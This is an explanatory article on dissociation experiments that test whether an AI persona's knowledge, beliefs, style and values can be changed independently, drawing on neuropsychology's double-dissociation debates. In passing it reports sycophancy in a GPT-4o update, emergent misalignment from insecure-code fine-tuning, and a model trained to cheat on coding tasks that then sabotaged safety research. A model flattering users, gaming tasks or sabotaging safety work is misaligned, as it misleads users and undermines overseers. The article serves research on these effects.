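# Dissociation experiments on AI personas: testing whether knowledge, beliefs, style and values can be changed independently

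## What is changed and what is measured

A dissociation experiment on an AI persona tests whether one part of a chatbot's character can change while the other parts stay the same. Researchers alter one part, such as the tone of the replies, and then measure that part and the others. The logic comes from neuropsychology, where researchers compare the abilities patients lose after brain damage with those they keep.

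Chatbot developers face the same question in ordinary product work. In August 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-5 model warmer because users had found it too formal. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, meaning flattery and agreement with users who are wrong. OpenAI had reason to check, because an earlier update to its GPT-4o model had turned out sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, that update's offline evaluations had generally looked good. Some expert testers had worried about its tone and style, but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing.

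A developer who makes an assistant warmer needs to check for other changes besides its tone. The assistant may have become less accurate, it may retain the facts but stop stating them when a user objects, or it may have started to put the user's comfort ahead of the user's health.

### The four components

The assistant persona is the character a chat model speaks as by default. A language model first learns to predict text (pre-training), and so learns to write in the voice of many characters. Developers then train it on conversations between a user and an "Assistant" (post-training), which makes the Assistant its default character. *The Assistant Axis* reports a direction in the internal activity of several models that tracks how far a model is operating in this default mode.

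The persona has four components: knowledge, beliefs, style and values. Each needs its own kind of test, and questions about antibiotics can illustrate all four.

Knowledge is what the model can answer correctly when asked a neutral question, such as "Do antibiotics kill viruses?" Researchers check the answers against a key, usually using a benchmark such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

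A belief is what the model treats as true across contexts, including when a user challenges it or when the model has to act on it. A model can correctly answer a neutral question about whether antibiotics work against viruses, yet still agree with a user who says, "I took amoxicillin and my flu was gone in two days, so you're wrong about viruses, aren't you?" *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a roughly similar test, counting how often a model confirmed a user's wrong solution to a problem.

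Style is how the model says something, with the content held fixed. For example, a researcher might ask "Explain why I don't need antibiotics for my cold" and compare the warmth of two replies that give the same advice. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier to recognise which of 11 characters a reply came from.

A model's values are what it prioritizes when aims conflict, and they show in its choices as well as its statements. For example, a user might write, "My father is proud of curing his flu with leftover antibiotics. Write him a message that will make him happy." The model can please the father or warn him, and its choices over many such cases show which aim it tends to prioritize. Maiya and colleagues measured choices more indirectly. They told a model to adopt one of two traits without revealing which it had chosen, had a second model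 infer the choice from the reply, and used 25,000 such judgments to rank about 150 traits.

### Four ways to change a model

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a text into a prediction of what comes next. Fine-tuning changes those weights by training a finished model further on a smaller set of new examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a desired reply, and training makes that reply more probable. Other forms of fine-tuning use comparisons between replies, or scores. Maiya and colleagues, for instance, had one model reply in character, based on a written list of about ten traits, and trained another model on comparisons that ranked those replies above its own ordinary ones.

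An adapter is a small trained add-on that leaves the original weights unchanged. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W. The model then computes with W + sBA, where s sets the strength. The adapter's rank is the length of the shorter side of B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 64, the adapter holds about 3% as many numbers as W. Researchers can turn s up or down, remove the adapter, or combine it with another one.

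Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers that represent the text inside the model while it runs, and leaves its weights unchanged. In the usual method, which Lambert describes in *Crafting Model Character and Products*, researchers collect replies that show a trait and replies that suppress it, average the activations of each group at one layer of the network, and subtract the second average from the first to get a direction v. As the model writes, they replace each activation h at that layer with h + αv. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it.

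Ablation removes part of a model's activations or weights to see what the model loses. For an activation h and a direction v of length 1, h − (h·v)v is the activation with its component along v removed. A trait may occupy more than one direction, so *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) finds a direction that distinguishes prompts with a persona instruction from those without one, removes it, and repeats the search on what remains. To ablate weights, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, kept the connections that matter most for a given persona and switched off the others, up to 60% of the connections in a layer. Lambert warns that this could damage fluency, recall or reasoning in ways that coarse benchmarks miss.

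### The leakage matrix

The results of such an experiment fit naturally in a table called the leakage matrix, with interventions as rows, components as columns and measured changes as entries. In each row, the intended change is the target effect, and every other change is leakage. The invented figures below show the change in percentage points in four scores: correct answers, true claims the model maintains when challenged, replies that raters call warm, and replies that put accuracy above pleasing the user when the two conflict.

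| Intervention | Knowledge | Beliefs | Style | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on warm replies | 0 | −9 | +35 | −6 |
| Fine-tuning on new medical facts | +22 | +15 | 0 | 0 |

In the warmth row, style changed and knowledge did not. This single dissociation is weak evidence on its own, because the knowledge test might be too easy to detect any damage. In the second row, the knowledge score changed and style did not, so the two rows together form a double dissociation between style and knowledge. It appears in the matrix as a two-by-two block with large entries on one diagonal and zeros on the other. Style and beliefs do not form such a block because the warmth training changed both, although the facts training changed beliefs without changing style.

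Maiya and colleagues published results that can serve as a small, real example of a leakage matrix. They trained a "loving" persona into the model Qwen 2.5 7B, and its MMLU score barely moved, from 74.1% to 74.4%. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer with a popular falsehood, the score fell from 54.7% to 47.4%, with a standard error of 1.2 points on each figure. They conclude that only a deliberately "misaligned" persona brought notable losses of capability. That is fair for MMLU, but it overlooks the seven-point drop on TruthfulQA, the benchmark closest to measuring belief. Testing Qwen on MMLU alone would have missed this drop. The same persona left TruthfulQA almost flat on Llama 3.1 8B (45.9% to 45.4%) and raised it on Gemma 3 4B (43.9% to 46.6%), so a leakage matrix describes one model under one training recipe.

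### Separate settings or one character

There are two views of what the off-diagonal entries, which measure an intervention's effects on components it doesn't target, should generally look like. One is that the components are separate settings, so a clean enough intervention will change only its target. Another is that training is evidence about which character is speaking, so changing one trait also changes others that go with it.

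ChatGPT's menus reflect the separate-settings view. Since December 2025, users have been able to make ChatGPT's responses more or less warm (Engadget, *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*). OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* promises "the same capabilities" whichever setting they choose, and OpenAI's help page on personalities says the choice does not change the safety rules.

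Models learn most of what they know in pre-training, from far more text than post-training supplies. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, post-training mainly teaches a model which formats to use with users. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists the support for it: researchers can adapt a pre-trained model to complex tasks with a few examples, changes to a few parameters, or a good prompt. If so little is enough, a model's style can change without changing its knowledge. A result from Maiya and colleagues is consistent with this. When asked where to buy steroids, Llama 3.1 8B refused in each of five trained voices, from sarcastic to poetic.

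The second argument is geometric. Lambert describes work that extracted ten personality directions from a model's activations and found that directions for different traits were close to orthogonal (at right angles). Steering for warmth adds αv to the activation h, where v is the warmth direction and α is the steering strength. The reading along another trait's direction u is then (h + αv)·u = h·u + α(v·u). If u and v are orthogonal, the last term is zero, so warmth increases and the other reading stays the same. But this holds only at the layer where the researcher intervenes. Later layers combine the directions non-linearly, so the other trait can still change in the model's final behaviour.

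Wang (2025), in *The Geometry of Persona*, draws the boldest conclusion, that personality is a "plug-in" that developers can add or remove without harming reasoning. The evidence is thin because Wang tested one model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained the trait directions under a penalty that pushed them towards orthogonality, and gives no reasoning scores from before and after steering. Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis object that its key terms are vague and that many tasks need a good deal of post-training before performance levels off. *Represented but misread* (2026) adds that post-training changed weights in early layers and affected the quality of models' judgments. It also reports that in some models less of the relevant information reached the point where the model answers, so a model may keep a fact but become worse at using it.

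The clearest statement of the opposing view is the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out in February 2026. They compare a language model to an author who can write many characters, of which the Assistant is one. The formal version in *The persona selection model* treats post-training as an update on evidence. Pre-training leaves the model with a probability distribution over characters the Assistant might be. Each training example, a prompt x with a reply y, then shifts weight towards the characters who would have answered x with y. In symbols,

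P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character).

One way to predict the effect of a narrow change is to ask what sort of person would give the replies used in training. Someone who inserts security holes into code without being asked is more likely than most people to be malicious, so fine-tuning on such code should make the Assistant more malicious in other contexts. Experiments had already found this effect, which is called emergent misalignment. In a clearer case of one component affecting another, training a model to use archaic bird names also changed its factual claims. It gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were still the 19th century.

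The best evidence for the persona selection model comes from keeping the training replies the same while changing what they imply about the persona. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the theory, reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research. This wider change disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for the cheating. That is hard to explain if cheating is a separate setting, but it fits a change in persona, because a person who cheats on request is following instructions.

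Marks and colleagues do not claim that the persona explains everything an assistant does, or that the Assistant is one consistent character in every context. These limits leave room for an objection that a commenter raised in the LessWrong discussion of *The persona selection model*. The commenter argued that the theory would have fitted just as well if models trained on insecure code had stayed benign, because most people who write such code are careless rather than malicious. One of the authors replied that the training examples look egregious, with security holes inserted for no apparent reason. The commenter answered that developers write such code every day.

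The two could not agree on which character fits the examples better, and the prediction depends on the answer. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that careless programmers are ten times as common as saboteurs, and that a careless programmer would write a given insecure reply with probability 0.3 and a saboteur with probability 0.5. After one example, the careless programmer is still six times as likely. After ten, if each counts as independent evidence, the saboteur is more than 16 times as likely, because (0.5/0.3)^10 is about 165. If the careless programmer were even a slightly better fit, more data would favor the careless programmer instead. The commenter's proposal to state what should change before training seems right.

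Other results show that a change can spread beyond its intended context, but not that several traits change together. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a rash of goblin metaphors to a reward meant only for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. As mentions rose under the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Training the model to offer this personality therefore changed its behaviour elsewhere, although choosing a personality from a menu may not. Across 120 fine-tuned models, Zhao and colleagues found that a behaviour tended to stay narrower when the model's internal state under the training prompt lay further from its default persona (a correlation of 0.72 for one of the two underlying models and 0.59 for the other).

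Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained models to give unsafe advice on one topic and found that the rate of unsafe advice on other topics closely tracked the rate on the trained topic. Weaker training reduced the spread to other topics, but mainly because it also weakened the effect on the trained topic. Training only the last three layers gave less spread for the same effect on the trained topic, once the model had learned the behaviour well. All three studies follow one behaviour across prompts or topics and don't test whether a change in style also changes beliefs or values, so none of them fills in a row of the leakage matrix.

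A fair test would be to fine-tune an assistant on warm replies to messages that contain no factual dispute or conflict of aims. If the components can be changed independently, only the style measurements should change. Under the persona selection model, other changes depend on what else is true of people in the pre-training text who write this warmly to strangers. If they also tend to avoid contradicting anyone, the assistant should give way more often when a user insists on a falsehood, even though it answers neutral questions as well as before.

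## What a double dissociation proves and what it does not

In the invented leakage matrix, warmth training changed style but not knowledge, and training on medical facts changed knowledge but not style. This result may not be enough to show that style and knowledge are separate parts of the model. Neuropsychologists have inferred separate parts of the brain from similar results since the 1950s, and they have argued for nearly as long about when the evidence supports that inference.

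### Teuber's argument

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the double dissociation in 1955. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) sets out his argument in detail. Teuber started from the finding that damage to both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. If a patient with this damage can still tell things apart by touch, the temporal lobes might serve sight but not touch, or they might serve both, with sight more easily impaired by damage.

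Experiments on rats by Karl Lashley gave Teuber reason to worry about fragility. Destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, the brain's outer layer, disrupted the rat's habit of running a complex maze, no matter which part was destroyed. Losses of up to 50% left the habit of running a simpler maze intact. A rat missing 30% of its cortex would therefore fail the complex maze and pass the simpler one because the complex maze needed more cortex, not because the rat had lost a special area for complex mazes.

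Teuber's remedy was to look for a second patient with the reverse pattern. Suppose patient A has temporal damage, fails the visual task and passes the touch task, while patient B has damage somewhere else, passes the visual task and fails the touch task. A's failure on the visual task shows that the task depends on the area A has lost, and B's success shows that it does not depend on the area B has lost. B's failure on the touch task rules out the rival explanation of A's results, that touch is simply the sturdier skill. By the same reasoning, the touch task depends on B's damaged area and not on A's.

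Teuber called such evidence "conclusive proof", but Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that the conclusion does not follow logically. Later neuropsychologists dropped the requirement that the two patients have damage in different places. They used double dissociations to argue that two tasks depend on different mental processes, wherever in the brain they happen.

*Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes a well-known example involving two reading disorders. English has regular words such as "tint" and irregular words such as "pint". Psychologists call possible but meaningless strings such as "wint" non-words. Patient KT read every regular word and non-word correctly but only 47% of irregular words. Patient WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest non-words. A difference in difficulty could explain either patient's results alone but not both,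 because KT's would require irregular words to be harder than non-words and WB's would require the reverse.

The usual explanation is that people read by two routes. One looks up whole words, and the other turns letters into sounds by rule. KT has lost much of the first route and so has trouble with "pint", while WB has lost the second and cannot pronounce "wint". Bullinaria notes that the data also fit models in which the parts work one after the other instead of side by side. So even if a double dissociation shows that there are separate parts, it doesn't show how they are arranged.

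### Resource artefacts

A weaker pattern looks like a double dissociation but can arise in a system with only one part. In the made-up scores below, both tasks draw on a single resource, such as a stock of working neurons, and the two patients have lost different amounts of it.

| | Resource left | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Patient A | 70% | 60 | 90 |
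| Patient B | 30% | 40 | 20 |

Patient A does better on Task 2 than on Task 1, and patient B does better on Task 1 than on Task 2. But B is worse than A on both tasks, as one would expect of someone with more damage. Performance on Task 1 drops early and then declines slowly as damage increases, whereas performance on Task 2 holds up under light damage and collapses under heavy damage. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice called this kind of pattern a resource artefact.

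To exclude a single-resource explanation, Shallice compared the patients on each task instead of comparing the tasks within each patient. Patient A must do significantly better than patient B on one task, and B must do significantly better than A on the other. A single resource cannot produce this cross-over if having more of it never makes anyone worse at either task. KT and WB appear to meet the condition. KT reads non-words far better than WB, and WB reads irregular words better than KT (90% against 47%), assuming that WB's score for real words in general holds for irregular ones.

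Davies explains why requiring each patient to be "normal" on one task and "impaired" on the other does not solve the problem. Suppose any score of 90 or more counts as normal. One patient scores 91 on Task 1 and 60 on Task 2, and another scores 88 on Task 1 and 97 on Task 2. By this cutoff, each patient is normal on one task and impaired on the other. But the gap between 91 and 88 may be noise, in which case the second patient may just have more of a resource that both tasks use.

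The same mistake is easy to make with language models. Light fine-tuning on almost anything might lower a model's score by 40 points on a fragile test and 10 on a sturdy one, while heavy fine-tuning lowers the scores by 60 and 80. If the light run used warm replies and the heavy run used legal documents, each would seem to target a different component, when both had only degraded the model by different amounts. This is one reason to match doses and to read a leakage matrix down its columns as well as along its rows. Each column shows which intervention affected a given component more.

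### What one process cannot do

Shallice's cross-over test assumes that having more of the resource never lowers performance. That is reasonable for brain damage, but an intervention on a chat model can easily raise one score and lower another. For example, steering the model along a single direction in its activations might make its replies warmer and make it less willing to correct the user. In 1988 the psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a stricter criterion, called reversed association, that also covers this case.

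Suppose one quantity r determines the scores on both tasks, so that Task 1 = f(r) and Task 2 = g(r). The functions can have any shape as long as each is monotone, meaning that it never switches between rising and falling. A state-trace plot shows the score on Task 1 along the horizontal axis and the score on Task 2 along the vertical axis, with one point for each patient or condition. Because both scores depend only on r, all the points lie on a single curve. From left to right, the curve never goes down if f and g both rise with r, and never goes up if one rises and the other falls, so it cannot go up in one part and down in another.

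Patients A and B score (60, 90) and (40, 20) on Tasks 1 and 2, so the line from B to A goes up. If a third patient, C, scores (80, 20), the line from A to C goes down. No single monotone process fits all three patients, as long as the differences are too large to be noise. If both functions rise with r, C must have more r than A because C scores higher on Task 1, but must also have less because C scores lower on Task 2. If f rises and g falls, A and C fit, but B does not. B scores lower than A on Task 1 and so must have less r, which should give B at least 90 on Task 2 instead of 20. Swapping which function rises only relabels r.

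Suppose the invented leakage matrix is plotted with change in style on the horizontal axis and change in knowledge on the vertical. The original model is at (0, 0), the warm one at (35, 0) and the medical one at (0, 22). The warm and medical models cross over, so they would count as a good double dissociation by Shallice's test. But a single dial running from dry and informative to warm and chatty, with the original model in the middle, could produce all three points. Turning it toward the dry end would raise the knowledge score and leave style at its floor, while turning it toward the warm end would raise warmth and leave knowledge unchanged.

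Researchers could settle this with a combined condition. If they trained the two changes as adapters, they could load both into one copy of the model. Suppose the result were 30 points warmer and 20 points more knowledgeable than the original. The dial could not produce this, because it trades warmth against knowledge, and a process that raises both together could not have produced the separate warm and medical models. At least two things must therefore be varying independently. The plot would not show what they are, or whether either should be called "style" or "knowledge".

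### Double dissociations in networks without modules

From the 1990s, psychologists tested Teuber's inference by damaging artificial neural networks whose structure they knew. The best-known result is in David Plaut's 1995 paper *Double dissociation without modularity*. Plaut used a network, built with Shallice, that read 40 words by converting spelling to meaning and then meaning to sound. A set of "clean-up" units pulled a roughly correct meaning towards the exact one. Each meaning was a set of hand-made features, and concrete words had more of them than abstract words.

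Plaut's network had no separate systems for abstract and concrete words, but damage could still impair its reading of mainly one kind. Removing connections on the way from spelling to meaning mainly impaired abstract words, and removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly impaired concrete ones. Human patients show both patterns. Patient CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while patient PW read 13% and 67%. These scores cross over in the way Shallice requires, and psychologists had taken them as evidence of separate systems for the two kinds of word.

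Bullinaria thinks the dispute over this result is mostly about the word "module". The two damaged places do different jobs, and the two kinds of word depend on them to different degrees, because words with many features depend more on the clean-up. That seems right, and it means the double dissociation correctly detected two different parts. But it would be a mistake to name the parts after the tests. A researcher who finds that style and beliefs dissociate in a chat model could make the same mistake if the real difference is between, for example, planning a reply and wording it.

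In another 1995 paper, Bullinaria and Nick Chater took the more conservative position that damage to a large network in which every unit contributes a little to every answer produces dissociations in one direction only. During training, regular items push the connection weights the same way, so their effects add up, while exceptions push in conflicting directions. Regular items therefore end up further from the threshold at which an answer becomes wrong, and when damage weakens the signals, exceptions cross that threshold first. The network loses "pint" before "tint", as KT did, and does not show WB's pattern.

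On this view, double dissociations in small networks are often artifacts of the networks' size. Bullinaria measured how much each hidden unit contributed to an output, as a share of the output's total input. In a network with 30 hidden units, many individual contributions were larger than the total because negative contributions offset them, so removing one unit could severely impair performance on the items that depended on it. With 100 hidden units, very few contributions were that large. As Bullinaria and Chater enlarged their networks, the double dissociations turned into single ones. Avoiding these artifacts can take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires.

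Juola and Plunkett (1998) showed in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that random damage to a single mechanism can produce a double dissociation. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to form English plurals and past tenses, then made 1,065 damaged copies of it, removing a random 3% of the connections from each. The copies' results varied along a rough bell curve. Some copies kept most of their irregular nouns and lost many regular verbs, and others did the reverse. Comparing one copy from each end of the curve gives a double dissociation.

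The network may have been unusually prone to this. Juola and Plunkett chose the stage of training at which it performed worst, expecting it to be most sensitive to damage. They also tested only 26 irregular nouns, of which the intact network got 20 right. Each lost noun therefore lowered the normalised score by five percentage points, so some of the spread comes from the test being short. Still, their point about selection holds for larger networks and longer tests. Neurologists write up their most striking patients, who come from the extremes of the distribution. If the difference between two scores varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, the most extreme of 1,065 cases in each direction will be about 16 points from the average. Someone who trains many adapters and reports the two cleanest will eventually find a double dissociation.

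Bullinaria later found an exception to the rule he and Chater had proposed. He varied how often a network saw irregular items during training compared with regular ones. Frequent items, like regular ones, are more robust to damage, so frequency can offset irregularity. The two effects roughly balanced when irregular items were about 30 times as frequent. For certain amounts of damage, removing hidden units and removing connections then produced a full cross-over, even in a network large enough to avoid the artefacts seen in small networks. Bullinaria wondered whether such a careful balance was unnatural, but irregular words tend to be frequent in real languages because people forget or regularise the rare ones.

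The exception shows why the items in two tests need to match in everything but the component under test. If the knowledge questions cover common textbook facts and the belief questions cover obscure ones, an apparent dissociation between knowledge and beliefs may really be one between common and obscure facts.

Real modules can also go undetected. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to the components of a simple electrical system and concludes that double dissociations in a modular system typically will not reveal its modules.

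### An inference to the best explanation

*How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) makes the objection without simulations. In its example, one athlete gets blisters from practising the javelin and another from practising the shot put. The blisters are on slightly different parts of the hand, so each athlete can still do the other's event. Both events use nearly all of the motor system, but if bodies were invisible and we saw only the javelins and shots in flight, we might conclude that they use different parts of it.

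Chater adds a case in which the two tasks use exactly the same parts. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally involve standing up and using the right hand. A person with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but cannot write with it. A person with injured legs can write sitting down but cannot reach the fruit. The double dissociation arises because each task has a back-up for a different part, so it reveals little about how healthy people do either task. Language models may have back-ups too. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) cites findings that researchers can remove most of a model's attention heads, the units that move information between words, with little loss of performance. If a test score does not change much after an ablation, this may show only that other parts of the model can do what the removed part did.

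Davies accepts that such alternatives exist but denies that they undermine neuropsychology. No evidence in any science logically entails the theory that explains it, and few neuropsychologists claimed that double dissociations did. They infer separate parts because separate parts explain the data better than the alternatives do, and they can change their minds when a better explanation appears. Davies suggests that critics question what double dissociations prove without raising the same doubt about other evidence, such as reaction times.

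For example, the leading model of memory in the 1960s held that information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. A patient called HM fitted this model, because he could repeat a string of digits but could not store new events. Then Elizabeth Warrington told Shallice about KF, who could recall only the first of two digits but learned new word pairs normally. Shallice replied that this was "theoretically impossible". Under the model it was, so psychologists moved towards models with a second route into long-term memory. KF's case was strong evidence against the earlier model, but it did not prove that a second route exists.

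Chater could agree with most of this. He thinks even a single dissociation can be strong evidence if a whole class of theories cannot reproduce it, and he objects to treating double dissociation as a general rule. The two disagree about how readily to infer separate parts before anyone has checked the alternatives. Chater's position is stronger here, since the simulations turned up several alternatives that nobody had thought to check. But with chat models, researchers can check them by repeating an intervention, changing its strength and looking inside the model, none of which a neurologist can do with a stroke patient.

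The objections also matter less here because a developer who wants a warmer assistant only needs a way to change style without changing beliefs, whether or not the two are separate modules. Chater's athletes are a problem for someone who wants to map the motor system, but they do show that a person can lose the ability to throw the javelin and still put the shot. A cross-over that recurs when the experiment is repeated with new random seeds likewise shows that two components can change independently in that model. It does not show that the usual ways of making a model warmer will leave its beliefs unchanged. And if the dissociation is a resource artefact, it is still no use to the developer, because it gives no independent control.

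### Assumptions that carry over to language models

Inferences from patients rest on assumptions about brains, and two of these apply very differently to language models. One is universality, the assumption that all healthy people share the same mental architecture. If it is false, KT and WB might differ because their minds had different parts before the damage. Neuropsychologists usually cannot check this because they seldom have test results from before an injury.

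Universality is easy to ensure with a language model, because researchers can copy the weights and apply a different intervention to each identical copy. They can also repeat an intervention exactly. Neuropsychologists rely heavily on single cases because averaging over patients is justified only if the patients have equivalent damage. Dissociations can still arise by chance among identical copies, as they did in Juola and Plunkett's damaged networks, which all began as the same network. Results from one model also may not hold for others. The "loving" persona lowered TruthfulQA scores on Qwen but raised them on Gemma.

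The other assumption is subtractivity, which holds that damage can remove or impair parts of the mind but cannot add new ones. A patient may find a new way to do a task, as the injured fruit-picker does, but only by using parts that were there before. Ablation roughly satisfies this assumption, but setting activations or weights to zero can put a model into a state that never occurred in training. A low score may then reflect general disruption rather than the loss of a particular function.

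Fine-tuning is designed to add new behavior to a model, so it may create the separation that the experiment then finds. Suppose a developer trains a model on warm replies mixed with accurate answers to exam questions. The model could learn to be warm and agreeable in conversation but precise when a question looks like it came from an exam. Its style score would rise and its knowledge score would stay the same. Those scores would describe the new model accurately, but they would be weak evidence that style and knowledge were separate in the original model.

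Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, zeroed weights in five models of about one billion parameters and scored the output for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Versions with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, showed 81% fewer symptoms than versions without it. But the mix of symptoms was similar, with an average correlation of 0.857 between the two versions. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have kept much of the models' existing organisation while making them far more resistant to damage. This matters for dissociation experiments because a fine-tuned model may appear to keep an ability only because the model is harder to damage.

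### A lesion study of language models

The strongest recent evidence for separate parts in language models comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). The study tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. In humans, these four domains rely on largely different brain networks. The tasks measure abilities rather than persona components, but the experiment closely follows Teuber's design.

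For each task the researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" calls for "are" next, and "The key on the table" calls for "is". They then scored every neuron in the model's feed-forward layers by

(z − z′) × ∂L/∂z,

where z is the neuron's activation on the original question, z′ is its activation on the altered one, and ∂L/∂z is how strongly the model's preference for the right answer depends on that neuron. A neuron scores high only if it responds to the difference between the questions and also affects the answer. The top 0.1% for each task came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model.

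To test whether these neurons mattered, Han and colleagues picked them using one task and disrupted them during another. They gave each chosen neuron the activation it would have had on the altered version of the new question. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they came from different domains. Disrupting language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 points on tasks from other domains. Disrupting the neurons for other domains lowered accuracy on language tasks by about 0.4 points. The same share of neurons was disrupted each time, so this cross-over is hard to attribute to one intervention being stronger. All six models showed the overall pattern, although for social reasoning alone the difference was not statistically significant.

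The researchers also tested whether tasks in the same domain share neurons because they share vocabulary. Grouping the tasks by shared neurons matched the four domains much better than grouping them by prompt similarity. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a small early model that can do the language tasks but fails the reasoning tasks, and found that the three kinds of reasoning did not form separate groups.

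Their results from disrupting different numbers of neurons, though, support a more modest conclusion than the title suggests. In Qwen2.5-32B, disrupting the top 0.05% of neurons lowered performance by 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 outside it, a ratio of 12.9. Disrupting the top 5% lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points, a ratio of 2.6. The most important neurons are specialised, but many of those ranked below them seem to serve several domains. This is close to Chater's picture of a largely shared system with small special components. Han and colleagues also attribute the falling ratio to specialisation being concentrated in the top-ranked neurons, yet they still describe the whole architecture as modular.

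The size of the effects also depends on the method. Replacing an activation with its value for a question with a different answer removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When the researchers used average activations instead, the within-domain loss for physical reasoning in Qwen2.5-32B fell from 14.9 points to 1.8, while the loss in other domains was 0.6. The loss was still larger within the domain, but 1.8 points is much weaker evidence that these neurons are the model's system for physical reasoning.

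Han and colleagues chose neurons by their importance for one task and tested them on others, which protects their result against the selection problem. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* instead searched for sets of attention heads whose removal made a model's storytelling resemble a chosen type of aphasia, such as Broca's (broken grammar) or Wernicke's (fluent but empty speech). The search succeeded in 38 of 42 attempts, but it kept adding heads until a classifier recognised the target aphasia. Such a search could be expected to find opposite deficits even in a system where those deficits depend on many of the same components, and the sets of heads it found did overlap substantially.

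Failing to find a double dissociation proves little as well, because the result can depend on what researchers remove. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small networks on 11 tasks and compared two that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. In one type of network, removing the neurons most specialised for each task gave a score of 0.00 on an index of double dissociation. They then learned a rotation of the network's activations that gave each task its own set of directions, with each direction a mixture of many neurons. Removing those directions from the same network raised the index to 0.37, and a more flexible transformation raised it to 0.47.

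Their method searches for a separation, which makes finding one more likely, but they tested the result on held-out data. They also applied the method to grammar and meaning in language models, where the evidence is weaker because they checked which sentences counted as similar within each set of directions instead of removing the directions and testing the model. Still, if ablating single neurons harmed both style and beliefs, that would not show that the two are inseparable. Steering uses directions that combine many neurons, so it might still separate them.

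## Designing the experiment: doses, controls and statistics

To find out whether an assistant's style and values can change independently, researchers build one intervention that targets its style and another that targets its values. They check that each intervention changes its own target, apply it at several doses, and measure every component of the persona at every dose. Then they compare the two interventions at doses where they change their own targets by the same amount.

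### Building the interventions

Testing whether two traits are independent requires intervening on each of them, because the effect of changing A on B can differ, even in sign, from the effect of changing B on A. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards one behaviour at a time and scored 67 behaviours each time. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

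The two interventions should use the same method if possible. If researchers steer the model to change its style but fine-tune it to change its values, any difference in leakage may come from the method rather than the component.

Researchers have to confirm that an intervention changes its target before they look for leakage, because an intervention with no effect also leaves every other component unchanged. Ong and colleagues built a steering direction for each of their 67 behaviours, but intervened only with those that significantly changed the score for their own behaviour as intended. Between 47 and 52 directions passed, depending on the model. The researchers still measured the behaviours whose directions failed, as possible side effects of the other interventions.

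Researchers next choose a range of doses. For steering, the dose is the coefficient α. For fine-tuning, it can be the number of training steps or the scale s of an adapter. Scaling an adapter lets researchers train once and test many doses, though an adapter at half scale may not behave like one trained for half as long. The range should stop before the text breaks down, because a model that repeats itself does badly on almost any test. Ong and colleagues kept to doses that raised the perplexity of the replies, a measure of how improbable they are under the unsteered model, by no more than 20%. They used five evenly spaced doses within that range and sampled four replies per dose to each of 96 prompts, which gave 1,920 replies for each steered behaviour.

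Raw coefficients are hard to compare across layers because activations are much larger in some layers than in others. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, therefore measured dose in units of half the distance between the average activations for statements that express a trait and for statements that express its opposite. They then raised the dose one unit at a time until fluency dropped. A search over a few small raw coefficients can miss the best dose if it lies thousands of raw units away.

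### Why one dose can mislead

The result of a dissociation experiment can depend heavily on the dose. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), researchers steered a small model to rely more on documents in its prompt, and also tested how well it answered from memory. Without steering, it got 31.6% of the memory questions right. Its score stayed between 31.2% and 32.4% at doses from 10 to 25, but fell to 29.8% at a dose of 30 and to 28.2% at 40. A researcher who tested only a dose of 20 would have found no leakage into knowledge and missed the 3.4-point loss at 40.

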